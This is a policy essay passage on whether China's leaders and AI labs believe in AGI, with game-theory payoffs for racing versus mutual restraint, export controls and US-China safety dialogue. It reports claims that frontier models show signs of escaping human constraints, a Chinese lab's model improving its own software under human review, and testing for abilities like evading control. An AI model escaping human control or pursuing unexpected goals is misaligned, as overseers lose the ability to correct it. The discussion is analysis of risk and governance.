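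Xi then gave his longest public speech on AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, which he attended in person for the first time. He never mentioned AGI. He compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, the kind of general-purpose technology that Ding studies, and spent much of the speech offering developing countries training and cooperation. But he asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", and near the end he called for measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' reactions, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that Xi was not previously known to have mentioned loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

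Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, finds Xi's wording striking but warns against reading it as a Californian safety researcher would. Chinese officials also use "loss of control" for industrial systems that go wrong, and "controllable" used to mean that the state controlled the technology. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) similarly argues that "human control" in China effectively means control by Party bodies such as the internet regulator. Sheehan tentatively interprets a proverb Xi quoted, "A man of wisdom adapts to changes", to mean that policy could change if the technology does.

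The most explicit text so far is an essay published on November 16, 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. Qing (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"), writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals people don't expect and might even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, though some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. The warning appeared again on the journal's website eleven days later.

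Qing mentions the danger briefly, in a list with deepfakes and attacks on water and power systems, and doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Qing wants industry to have room to experiment, and suggests that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings and public health. The essay is a journal article, not a Politburo decision, but it is still evidence against the claim that the idea of an intelligence explosion hasn't reached the Party.

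These texts support the skeptics up to 2025 and Qian's intermediate position since then. Chinese leaders now treat AGI as a real subject of research and perhaps as a danger, but none has publicly said that it is near or that the first country to build it will dominate the others. Their public speeches are an imperfect guide to their plans. Xi was courting developing countries in Shanghai and would have had little reason to announce a race there, even if he had privately decided to run one.

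### Do the companies believe it?

The best evidence about DeepSeek is a leaked record of a meeting that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, held with investors in May 2026. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has not officially confirmed the record, but one of the company's investors told the newspaper National Business Daily that it was genuine. The newspaper's digest of the meeting, Li and Wen's *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (2026), quotes Liang as saying that DeepSeek works only on the "main line" to AGI. It ignores 3D and video generation, and treats its consumer and business products as by-products. Liang told the investors that full commercialization was very far off, and that talking to him about product lines over the past three years would have been a waste of time. Founders do use AGI to raise money, but playing down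 commercial plans is an unusual way to attract investors.

Liang described a route to AGI that people at San Francisco's AI companies would recognize. It starts with models that reason step by step, followed by agents and then systems that keep learning as they work. Next comes what he called a "gradual singularity", when a model can do everything people do, including develop better AI. Robots come last. ifeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a selection of 52 remarks from his meeting with investors, reports Liang saying that DeepSeek builds its models first of all for its own use because that is the fastest way to AGI, a strategy that amounts to recursive self-improvement.

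Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, does use the name. In September 2025 its chief executive, Zhang Peng, told Reuters (2025) that superintelligence might arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass people only in some respects. A year later the company's founder, Tang Jie, announced that one of its models had spent two weeks improving the software that runs it. ifeng's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) reports that the work roughly tripled the system's throughput. In one case an AI agent traced a fault in how the system moved data between processors, and the repair cut the time lost from over 30% to under 1%. Tang said Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement, but "the smallest loop" already existed. People set the goals and reviewed every high-risk change.

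Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has gone further in public than either. In February 2025 he called AGI the company's ultimate goal and argued that it would create the world's largest industry, because wages make up about half of world output. By that September he was calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. This shows what Wu thinks, or what he wants customers and shareholders to think, but Johnson quotes it as a sign that "the Party-state" now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. Tencent's position is less clear. Its chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", but the company has also invested heavily in world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. The blogger jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect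 human-level AI but not superintelligence, though Wu is an exception if he believes what he says.

The economist Martin Chorzempa, who calls himself an outlier, thinks Chinese firms are more convinced about AGI than most people believe. He told Thompson that Moonshot, another leading lab, also names AGI as its goal, and that other labs discuss recursive self-improvement on their earnings calls. He said the Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers that expect to build on the hard work American labs will do on alignment and security.

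Many Chinese scientists believe in AGI but expect it to be developed in a different way. Qian finds that they repeatedly emphasize robots and the physical world. Zhang Bo, who pioneered research on AI robots in China in the 1980s, expects three stages: language models interact with people, then agents interact with virtual worlds, and finally machines with bodies interact with the real world. The computer scientist Andrew Yao also thinks AI needs a body to understand the physical world. In a commercial version of the argument, Wu says AI can't keep improving itself on stored data, which is limited to what people have already expressed, so it needs feedback from acting in the world. Improvement that depends on factories and robots would be much slower than improvement through software alone. If these scientists are right, a lead of a few months would matter far less than Aschenbrenner thinks.

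Qian also notices that this theory is well suited to a country with many factories and few advanced chips. The American theory, in which software improves software, suits a country where the reverse is true. Being convenient doesn't make either theory wrong. Chinese researchers don't all agree, and Liang, for example, says world models have little to do with the upper limit of intelligence.

The terms Chinese AI developers use can also obscure what they are doing. In February 2026 MiniMax, which Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. Neither used the Chinese phrase for recursive self-improvement, and the laboratory presented its research in terms of AI+ adoption targets. An American analyst who searches Chinese announcements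 for the terms San Francisco labs use could therefore miss this work and conclude that China isn't pursuing recursive self-improvement. That would also be mirror imaging, but it would lead the analyst to worry too little about China's efforts.

Chorzempa has the stronger argument about the companies, at least about the leading labs. Others were unconvinced about AGI when ChinaTalk surveyed the field in early 2025. Baidu's Robin Li said the most powerful AI was still far from AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, has contrasted China's practical use of AI with what he considers a philosophical American pursuit of AGI.

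### Where the money and chips go

In early 2025, the gap between Chinese and American spending looked like strong evidence that Chinese belief in AGI was weak. Alibaba had promised 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year. In 2024, Amazon had spent $77.8 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion and Google $52.6 billion. The Bank of China announced a trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support over five years, but it covered robots, new materials and low-altitude aviation as well as computing centers. Apart from DeepSeek, which then had no outside investors, no major Chinese AI start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, while OpenAI was worth $300 billion.

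Chinese investors have since become much bolder. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and by September had raised about HK$75.5 billion, or nearly $10 billion, in three rounds. That is about three times what the most valuable of those start-ups had been worth the year before. Wallstreetcn's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* reports that some 60% of the last round, about $3 billion, will pay for the next model, computing power and a system that Zhipu calls "fully self-training". Each model would be trained in environments built by its predecessor, on data largely generated and checked by models. DeepSeek has also taken outside money. These sums are still small by American standards, since Zhipu's total for 2026 is an eighth of what Amazon spent in 2024. Ke (2026), in *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑*, reports that Zhipu spent 2.13 billion yuan (about $320 million) on research and development in the first half of 2026, but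 that was more than twice its revenue.

The gap in computing power is wider. According to ifeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia H-class chips. He said China was 12 to 18 months behind the United States and was catching up using a twentieth of the computing power. That fraction is close to the estimate Anthropic cites for Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's in 2026, although the two figures measure different things.

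Low spending on computing power is weak evidence of what a company believes, though, if there is little to buy. Liang said that he believes in scaling and that DeepSeek's models are no larger because its chips don't allow it (ifeng, *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光*, 2026). He thought the software for Chinese chips was good enough and that the bottleneck was how many chips factories could make. But Tang, whose company Zhipu serves its customers from a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese accelerators, described tight memory, slow connections between chips, and documentation so poor that engineers often had to guess. Tang also gave a reason for restraint apart from belief or chips, which was limited data. Chinese labs typically train on 30 to 50 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and he said that with no more than that, simply enlarging a model brings limited gains.

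ChinaTalk's skeptic answered the scarcity argument by pointing to how China used the chips it had. China added an estimated million or more AI chips in 2024, enough in principle for several clusters of 100,000, but their owners spread them over many small data centers and left a lot of them underused. By this argument, anyone sure that AGI was close would have tried to gather them up. That is stronger evidence about the state than about the labs, because the Party could at least try to requisition chips from other companies, which Liang can't do. Mixed, older chips might have made a bad training cluster, so the state's restraint has a possible technical explanation, but it also fits the official texts well. The labs' spending looks like that of companies that believe in AGI but have limited money, while the state still spreads resources out despite having much more power to concentrate them.

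### How Aschenbrenner's forecast has done

Aschenbrenner expected the Party to take notice as AI began to automate software engineering, and to some extent it has. Between June 2024, when he published, and late 2026, AGI entered the Five-Year Plan, Xi gave a major speech on AI, and the Party's theory journal discussed an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner was also right to take Chinese labs seriously. The Wire China describes the 2026 releases of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 as a shock to people who had thought those labs were far behind or uninterested in the frontier. But he expected China to compete by outbuilding the United States, and so far its labs have stayed competitive with a small fraction of the computing power.

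The "extraordinary efforts" have not appeared. In early 2025, ChinaTalk wrote that it would change its view if the government or major investors radically centralized resources while changing their public tone. The tone has changed a little. Investors have put far more money into a few labs, but Zhipu raised its money by selling shares and convertible bonds in Hong Kong, which is how companies normally pay for expansion. There is no public evidence that the state is pooling chips or directing the labs as a single project.

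None of this refutes him, because he can say that the Party hasn't woken up to AGI yet. He set no date for that, but his timetable implies one. If AGI arrives in about 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows, a government that wakes up much later will have missed the contest he described. His forecast would clearly fail if China's leaders plainly believed superintelligence was close and still left their chips with carmakers and hospitals. That hasn't happened, so the link between belief and mobilization, the part of the forecast most open to the charge of mirror imaging, remains untested.

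The *Qiushi* essay hints at another outcome, in which Party officials take the intelligence explosion seriously and respond mainly with fear. But it is weak evidence, because warnings are easy to issue, and American AI executives have issued similar ones for years while building the technology as fast as they could.

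## How beliefs about China affect the argument for racing

When Derek Thompson talks to people about AI safety, he often hears that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. He adds that very intelligent people in the AI industry keep telling him they aren't China experts and then defending American strategy with claims about China.

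Mirror imaging could distort the claim that China won't slow down, because this is the step in the argument for racing that depends on how Americans interpret China. The step before it, that America can't slow down alone, is mostly a claim about AI, because it holds only if falling behind would be very harmful.

The evidence that China won't slow down is weaker than it looks. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called for slower AI development and tighter chip controls on China. China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". But *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang 2026, written with Matt Sheehan) points out that the official anger was overwhelmingly about how Amodei talked about China. Chinese technologists and policy specialists were mostly skeptical, either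 of Amodei's motives or of whether a slowdown could work, but some influential ones privately expressed interest in the idea. Washington has not publicly offered Beijing a mutual slowdown, so nobody has seen how Beijing would respond.

### A worked example

Suppose each country either races or holds back, and each outcome is scored by how good it is for the United States. The scores below are invented, and the two columns represent two views of what is at stake.

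| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | US prefers mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| US races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| US holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Suppose the chance that China holds back is q. If the United States holds back, its payoff is 3 if China does the same and 0 if China races, which averages 3q. If the United States races, its payoff is 4 if China holds back and 1 if China races, which averages 4q + 1(1 − q), or 3q + 1. Racing therefore has an average payoff 1 higher than holding back at every value of q. An American who was sure that China would race, and then learned that it would certainly hold back, should still race.

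In the second column, the United States would rather have mutual restraint than race alone. Holding back now has an expected payoff of 4q, and racing has one of 3q + 1(1 − q), or 2q + 1. Restraint is the better choice when q is above one half. If q is really 0.7 but American officials project their own ambitions onto Beijing and put it at 0.2, they will race when they should have held back.

People usually move from the first column to the second because of a belief about AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind racing also make a race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race raises the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy. A rival that expects permanent defeat has a reason to attack before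 the leader finishes. On this view, racing alone is worth much less than 4.

Someone even more worried about losing control might think that a second racer adds so much danger that, if China races, the United States would do better to hold back (valued at 2, say) than to race too (1). Restraint would then have an expected value of 2q + 2 and racing 2q + 1, so restraint would be better whatever the value of q, and beliefs about China would again make no difference. Those beliefs affect the choice only for people between these extremes, who would hold back if China did too but think being left behind is worse than a race.

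Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who spent 35 years helping American companies build businesses in China, thinks Washington is using the wrong game to model the competition. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he proposes a stag hunt instead, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The second column is a stag hunt if China's preferences match America's. Graylin concedes that national security may be closer to a prisoner's dilemma, but one played many times, so that each side can reward or punish what the other did last. He calls tit-for-tat the "mathematically optimal" strategy for this game, which is too strong, since no strategy is best against every opponent. Tit-for-tat also requires each side to see what the other has done, which is difficult in AI because a training run is much easier to hide than a tariff.

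Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can encourage restraint only if losing one round doesn't end the contest. Sheehan told Thompson in September 2026 that the prisoner's dilemma was real, but he doubted that superintelligence would give China a decisive strategic advantage. He was responding to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who has warned that a China with superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. Sheehan said nuclear security specialists have a very hard time believing this. If he is right, either country could survive losing a round, and the two governments could build up restraint over time even though each is tempted to race today. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington defense think tank CNAS, also finds that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. It advises the United States to prepare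 to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which makes sense only if the second country to reach AGI can still catch up.

### When racing makes the rival race

So far q, the chance that China holds back, has been fixed, but American behavior could change it. Suppose q is 0.4 if the United States holds back and 0.2 if it races. With the payoffs in the second column, restraint has an expected payoff of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, and racing has one of 2 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.4. Restraint is the better choice even though q stays below one half. If q were 0.4 in both cases, racing would be better, with an expected payoff of 1.8.

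The same drop isn't enough to favor restraint in the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoff would be 1.2 for restraint and 1.6 for racing. Restraint would have the higher payoff only if racing lowered q by more than 1/3, for example from 0.4 to below 0.07. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, then, China's intentions are irrelevant only if they don't depend much on what America does.

One argument is that belief in a race can be self-fulfilling. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh later argued in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, published in The Wire China, that the race to AGI was a "misleading narrative". If he is right, Americans who race because they believe that narrative may lead China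 to race too.

This could happen through fear or through imitation, because governments often decide what a technology is for by watching other governments. After He Jiankui created the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, although some Western enthusiasts for genetic enhancement had expected China to rush into it, free of Western moral objections. No major power was treating embryo editing as a strategic weapon, so Beijing had no example to follow, but it would have one with AI. Aschenbrenner has admitted the problem. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether his essay might wake up Beijing, he called it a difficult tradeoff and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read it.

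Some evidence suggests that Beijing reacts to America. The Politburo, for example, showed interest in *tongyong rengong zhineng* soon after ChatGPT came out. But it was probably reacting to an American product that would have appeared whether or not anyone in Washington talked about a race. The effect could also run the other way. A large American lead might convince Chinese leaders that they can't win and should negotiate, as Aschenbrenner hopes, and they might see American restraint as an opportunity. The drop from 0.4 to 0.2 is an assumption, and nobody has measured it.

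### What the missile gap does and doesn't show

Critics of the race framing often compare it to the missile gap. In the popular version of that story, Americans in the late 1950s believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, John F. Kennedy campaigned on the danger in 1960, and the United States started an arms race to close a gap that did not exist.

The supposed missile gap did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence judged that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. By September 1961, partly because of satellite photographs, analysts had lowered their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was lower still. The forecasters had considered what Soviet factories could produce, but Soviet leaders had chosen to build very few of their clumsy first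 missile, wait for a better one, and concentrate on shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe.

But projection was only part of the cause, because Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The American build-up also continued after officials corrected the mistake. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), a history of Kennedy's missile program, shows that the administration settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles after it knew the United States was ahead, and attributes the number largely to bargaining among the White House, the Pentagon, the Air Force and Congress. Christopher Preble's *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004) connects the issue to a wider quarrel over Dwight Eisenhower's tight defense budgets, which Kennedy wanted to raise anyway. This history suggests that better knowledge of China might not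 end the AI race by itself.

Moscow's next moves offer better support for the self-fulfilling part of the story. Many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the American lead, and former Soviet officials said Moscow later pursued superiority because it feared the United States. Historians still dispute how much of this the American build-up caused, since Soviet generals and missile designers had their own reasons to want more weapons.

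### Reasons to race even if China isn't racing

Intentions can change faster than capabilities. CNAS writes that AGI is not the North Star for China's AI community "at least not yet", but the Politburo could change that in a few meetings. An American policy that is sensible at today's value of q might be reckless a year later, and the United States couldn't quickly rebuild a lead it had given up. China's shortage of chips makes this less worrying, because leaders who decided to pursue AGI would still have to find the computing power. American agencies might notice that effort in time to respond, though they would have less warning if China could pool chips it already had.

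Chinese leaders might also take greater risks if they became convinced late that superintelligence was near. If they decided in 2028 that it was a year away, they would start from behind and be tempted to skip safety tests to catch up. A large American lead would make it less likely that they could catch up this way. But American breakthroughs are also what is most likely to convince them, so racing could convince them sooner.

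China may not need to race at all. Chorzempa describes Chinese labs as fast followers, which neither race nor hold back. An American pause would give such labs less to copy, which might slow them too, but they would also close the gap. How much that matters depends on the size of the American lead, which Graylin puts at two to three months and Liang put at 12 to 18. A six-month pause would use up the first lead and leave at least half of the second.

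Amodei uses the same reasoning to argue for staying ahead. He wrote that America's ability to slow down "will be limited by the lead" that its companies have, much as Aschenbrenner wanted a lead that would allow time for a pause. This reply is the hardest to dismiss because it holds even if nobody in the Chinese government believes in AGI, as long as some Chinese lab is close behind and keeps going. But a lead improves safety only if companies stop to use it, and competition among American labs could easily use up the time first.

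### Export controls

The case for export controls depends on both what China wants and when AGI arrives. If China wants supremacy and AGI is two or three years away, the case is very strong, because Chinese chipmakers couldn't replace Nvidia in time and the main long-run drawback, a stronger Chinese chip industry, would come after the contest was over.

If AGI is that close but Beijing mainly wants better factories and a secure Party, controls limit what China could do if its leaders later decided to pursue AGI. But controls also hurt the industries those leaders care about and signal to them that Washington considers AI decisive, which could lower q.

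On Ding's time scale, a stronger Chinese chip industry matters much more, and Graylin adds that it would leave the United States with less leverage later. Graylin would limit the controls to genuine military threats and to cyber, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. Broader controls mostly cost American companies sales if China's aims are largely commercial, but if its aims are military, there is a good case for controls on military uses however far off AGI is. Even Graylin accepts that controls might provide time to adapt in a war.

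China's behavior hints at which case applies. Washington now allows licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, but Graylin reports that Beijing made its companies seek approval to buy it, and that remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that none had been sold. In November 2026 Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" and said China was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. A government that thought AGI was two years off and decisive would surely have bought all the chips it could get. Beijing seems to be planning for a longer contest, and to accept a few years of slower progress in exchange for independence from American suppliers. Chinese companies may feel differently, since they were renting advanced chips in overseas data centers until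 Washington moved to restrict that too.

### Safety in parallel, and what Trump and Xi agreed

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes that the two countries pursue "AI safety in parallel". Each would reduce the dangers of its own systems because doing so serves its own security, whatever the other does. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now and would treat any as a bonus.

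Their officials and scientists would still meet to share warnings about new threats and methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens or evading human control. Some of this knowledge could also help a rival build better AI, so Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary. The talks would not rest on trust, since an American official can't verify a Chinese counterpart's promise, but the official can often tell after a few hours whether the other side has thought seriously about a problem. Sheehan would refuse to loosen chip controls in exchange for safety measures, and would leave the talks if that trade was all China wanted.

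This plan is attractive because it would work even in a prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't require China to hold back, and it makes the outcome in which both race less bad. But making the race safer also makes racing more tempting. If the value of "both race" in the second column rises from 1 to 2, the expected value of racing becomes q + 2, and restraint is the better choice only when q is above two-thirds instead of one half. Sheehan's talks might offset this by raising q, since leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will tend to assume that it has none.

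The American and Chinese governments made a small start at a summit in Washington in September 2026, where they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general is "super intelligence") and to open a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government agreed to slow anything down. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

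Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs reports. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no specific agreement on AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

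Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version goes further, but it covers how armed forces use AI, not how fast companies develop it. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". The meeting is therefore weak evidence that q has risen, though it shows that both leaders will talk about AI risks while they compete.

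### The opposite projection

Americans who want cooperation can also mirror-image, by assuming that Xi shares their safety worries when he calls for "human control". Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, argues that Americans are debating safety versus speed, while the main debate in China is about control versus speed. Lee says the Chinese debate is largely about whether AI will weaken the Party's hold over information and society.

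In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay listing six kinds of AI risk. He began with political security and warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest. To address the risks, he proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, and more Chinese technology, but not slower development. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so an American and a Chinese official could sign a statement on AI *anquan* with different dangers in mind.

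China may also care about frontier risks without showing it in American ways. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for such risks without publishing the results, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. China also requires companies to register and test their models, which a count of voluntary safety policies would miss. Many of its rules control what AI says online, though, so a count of regulations would exaggerate its concern about frontier risks. Some Chinese specialists share the fear in the *Qiushi* essay, but Lee thinks they have far less power than the security and industrial ministries. Lee also finds little sign in the Chinese military's public doctrine that anyone there is pressing for restraint.
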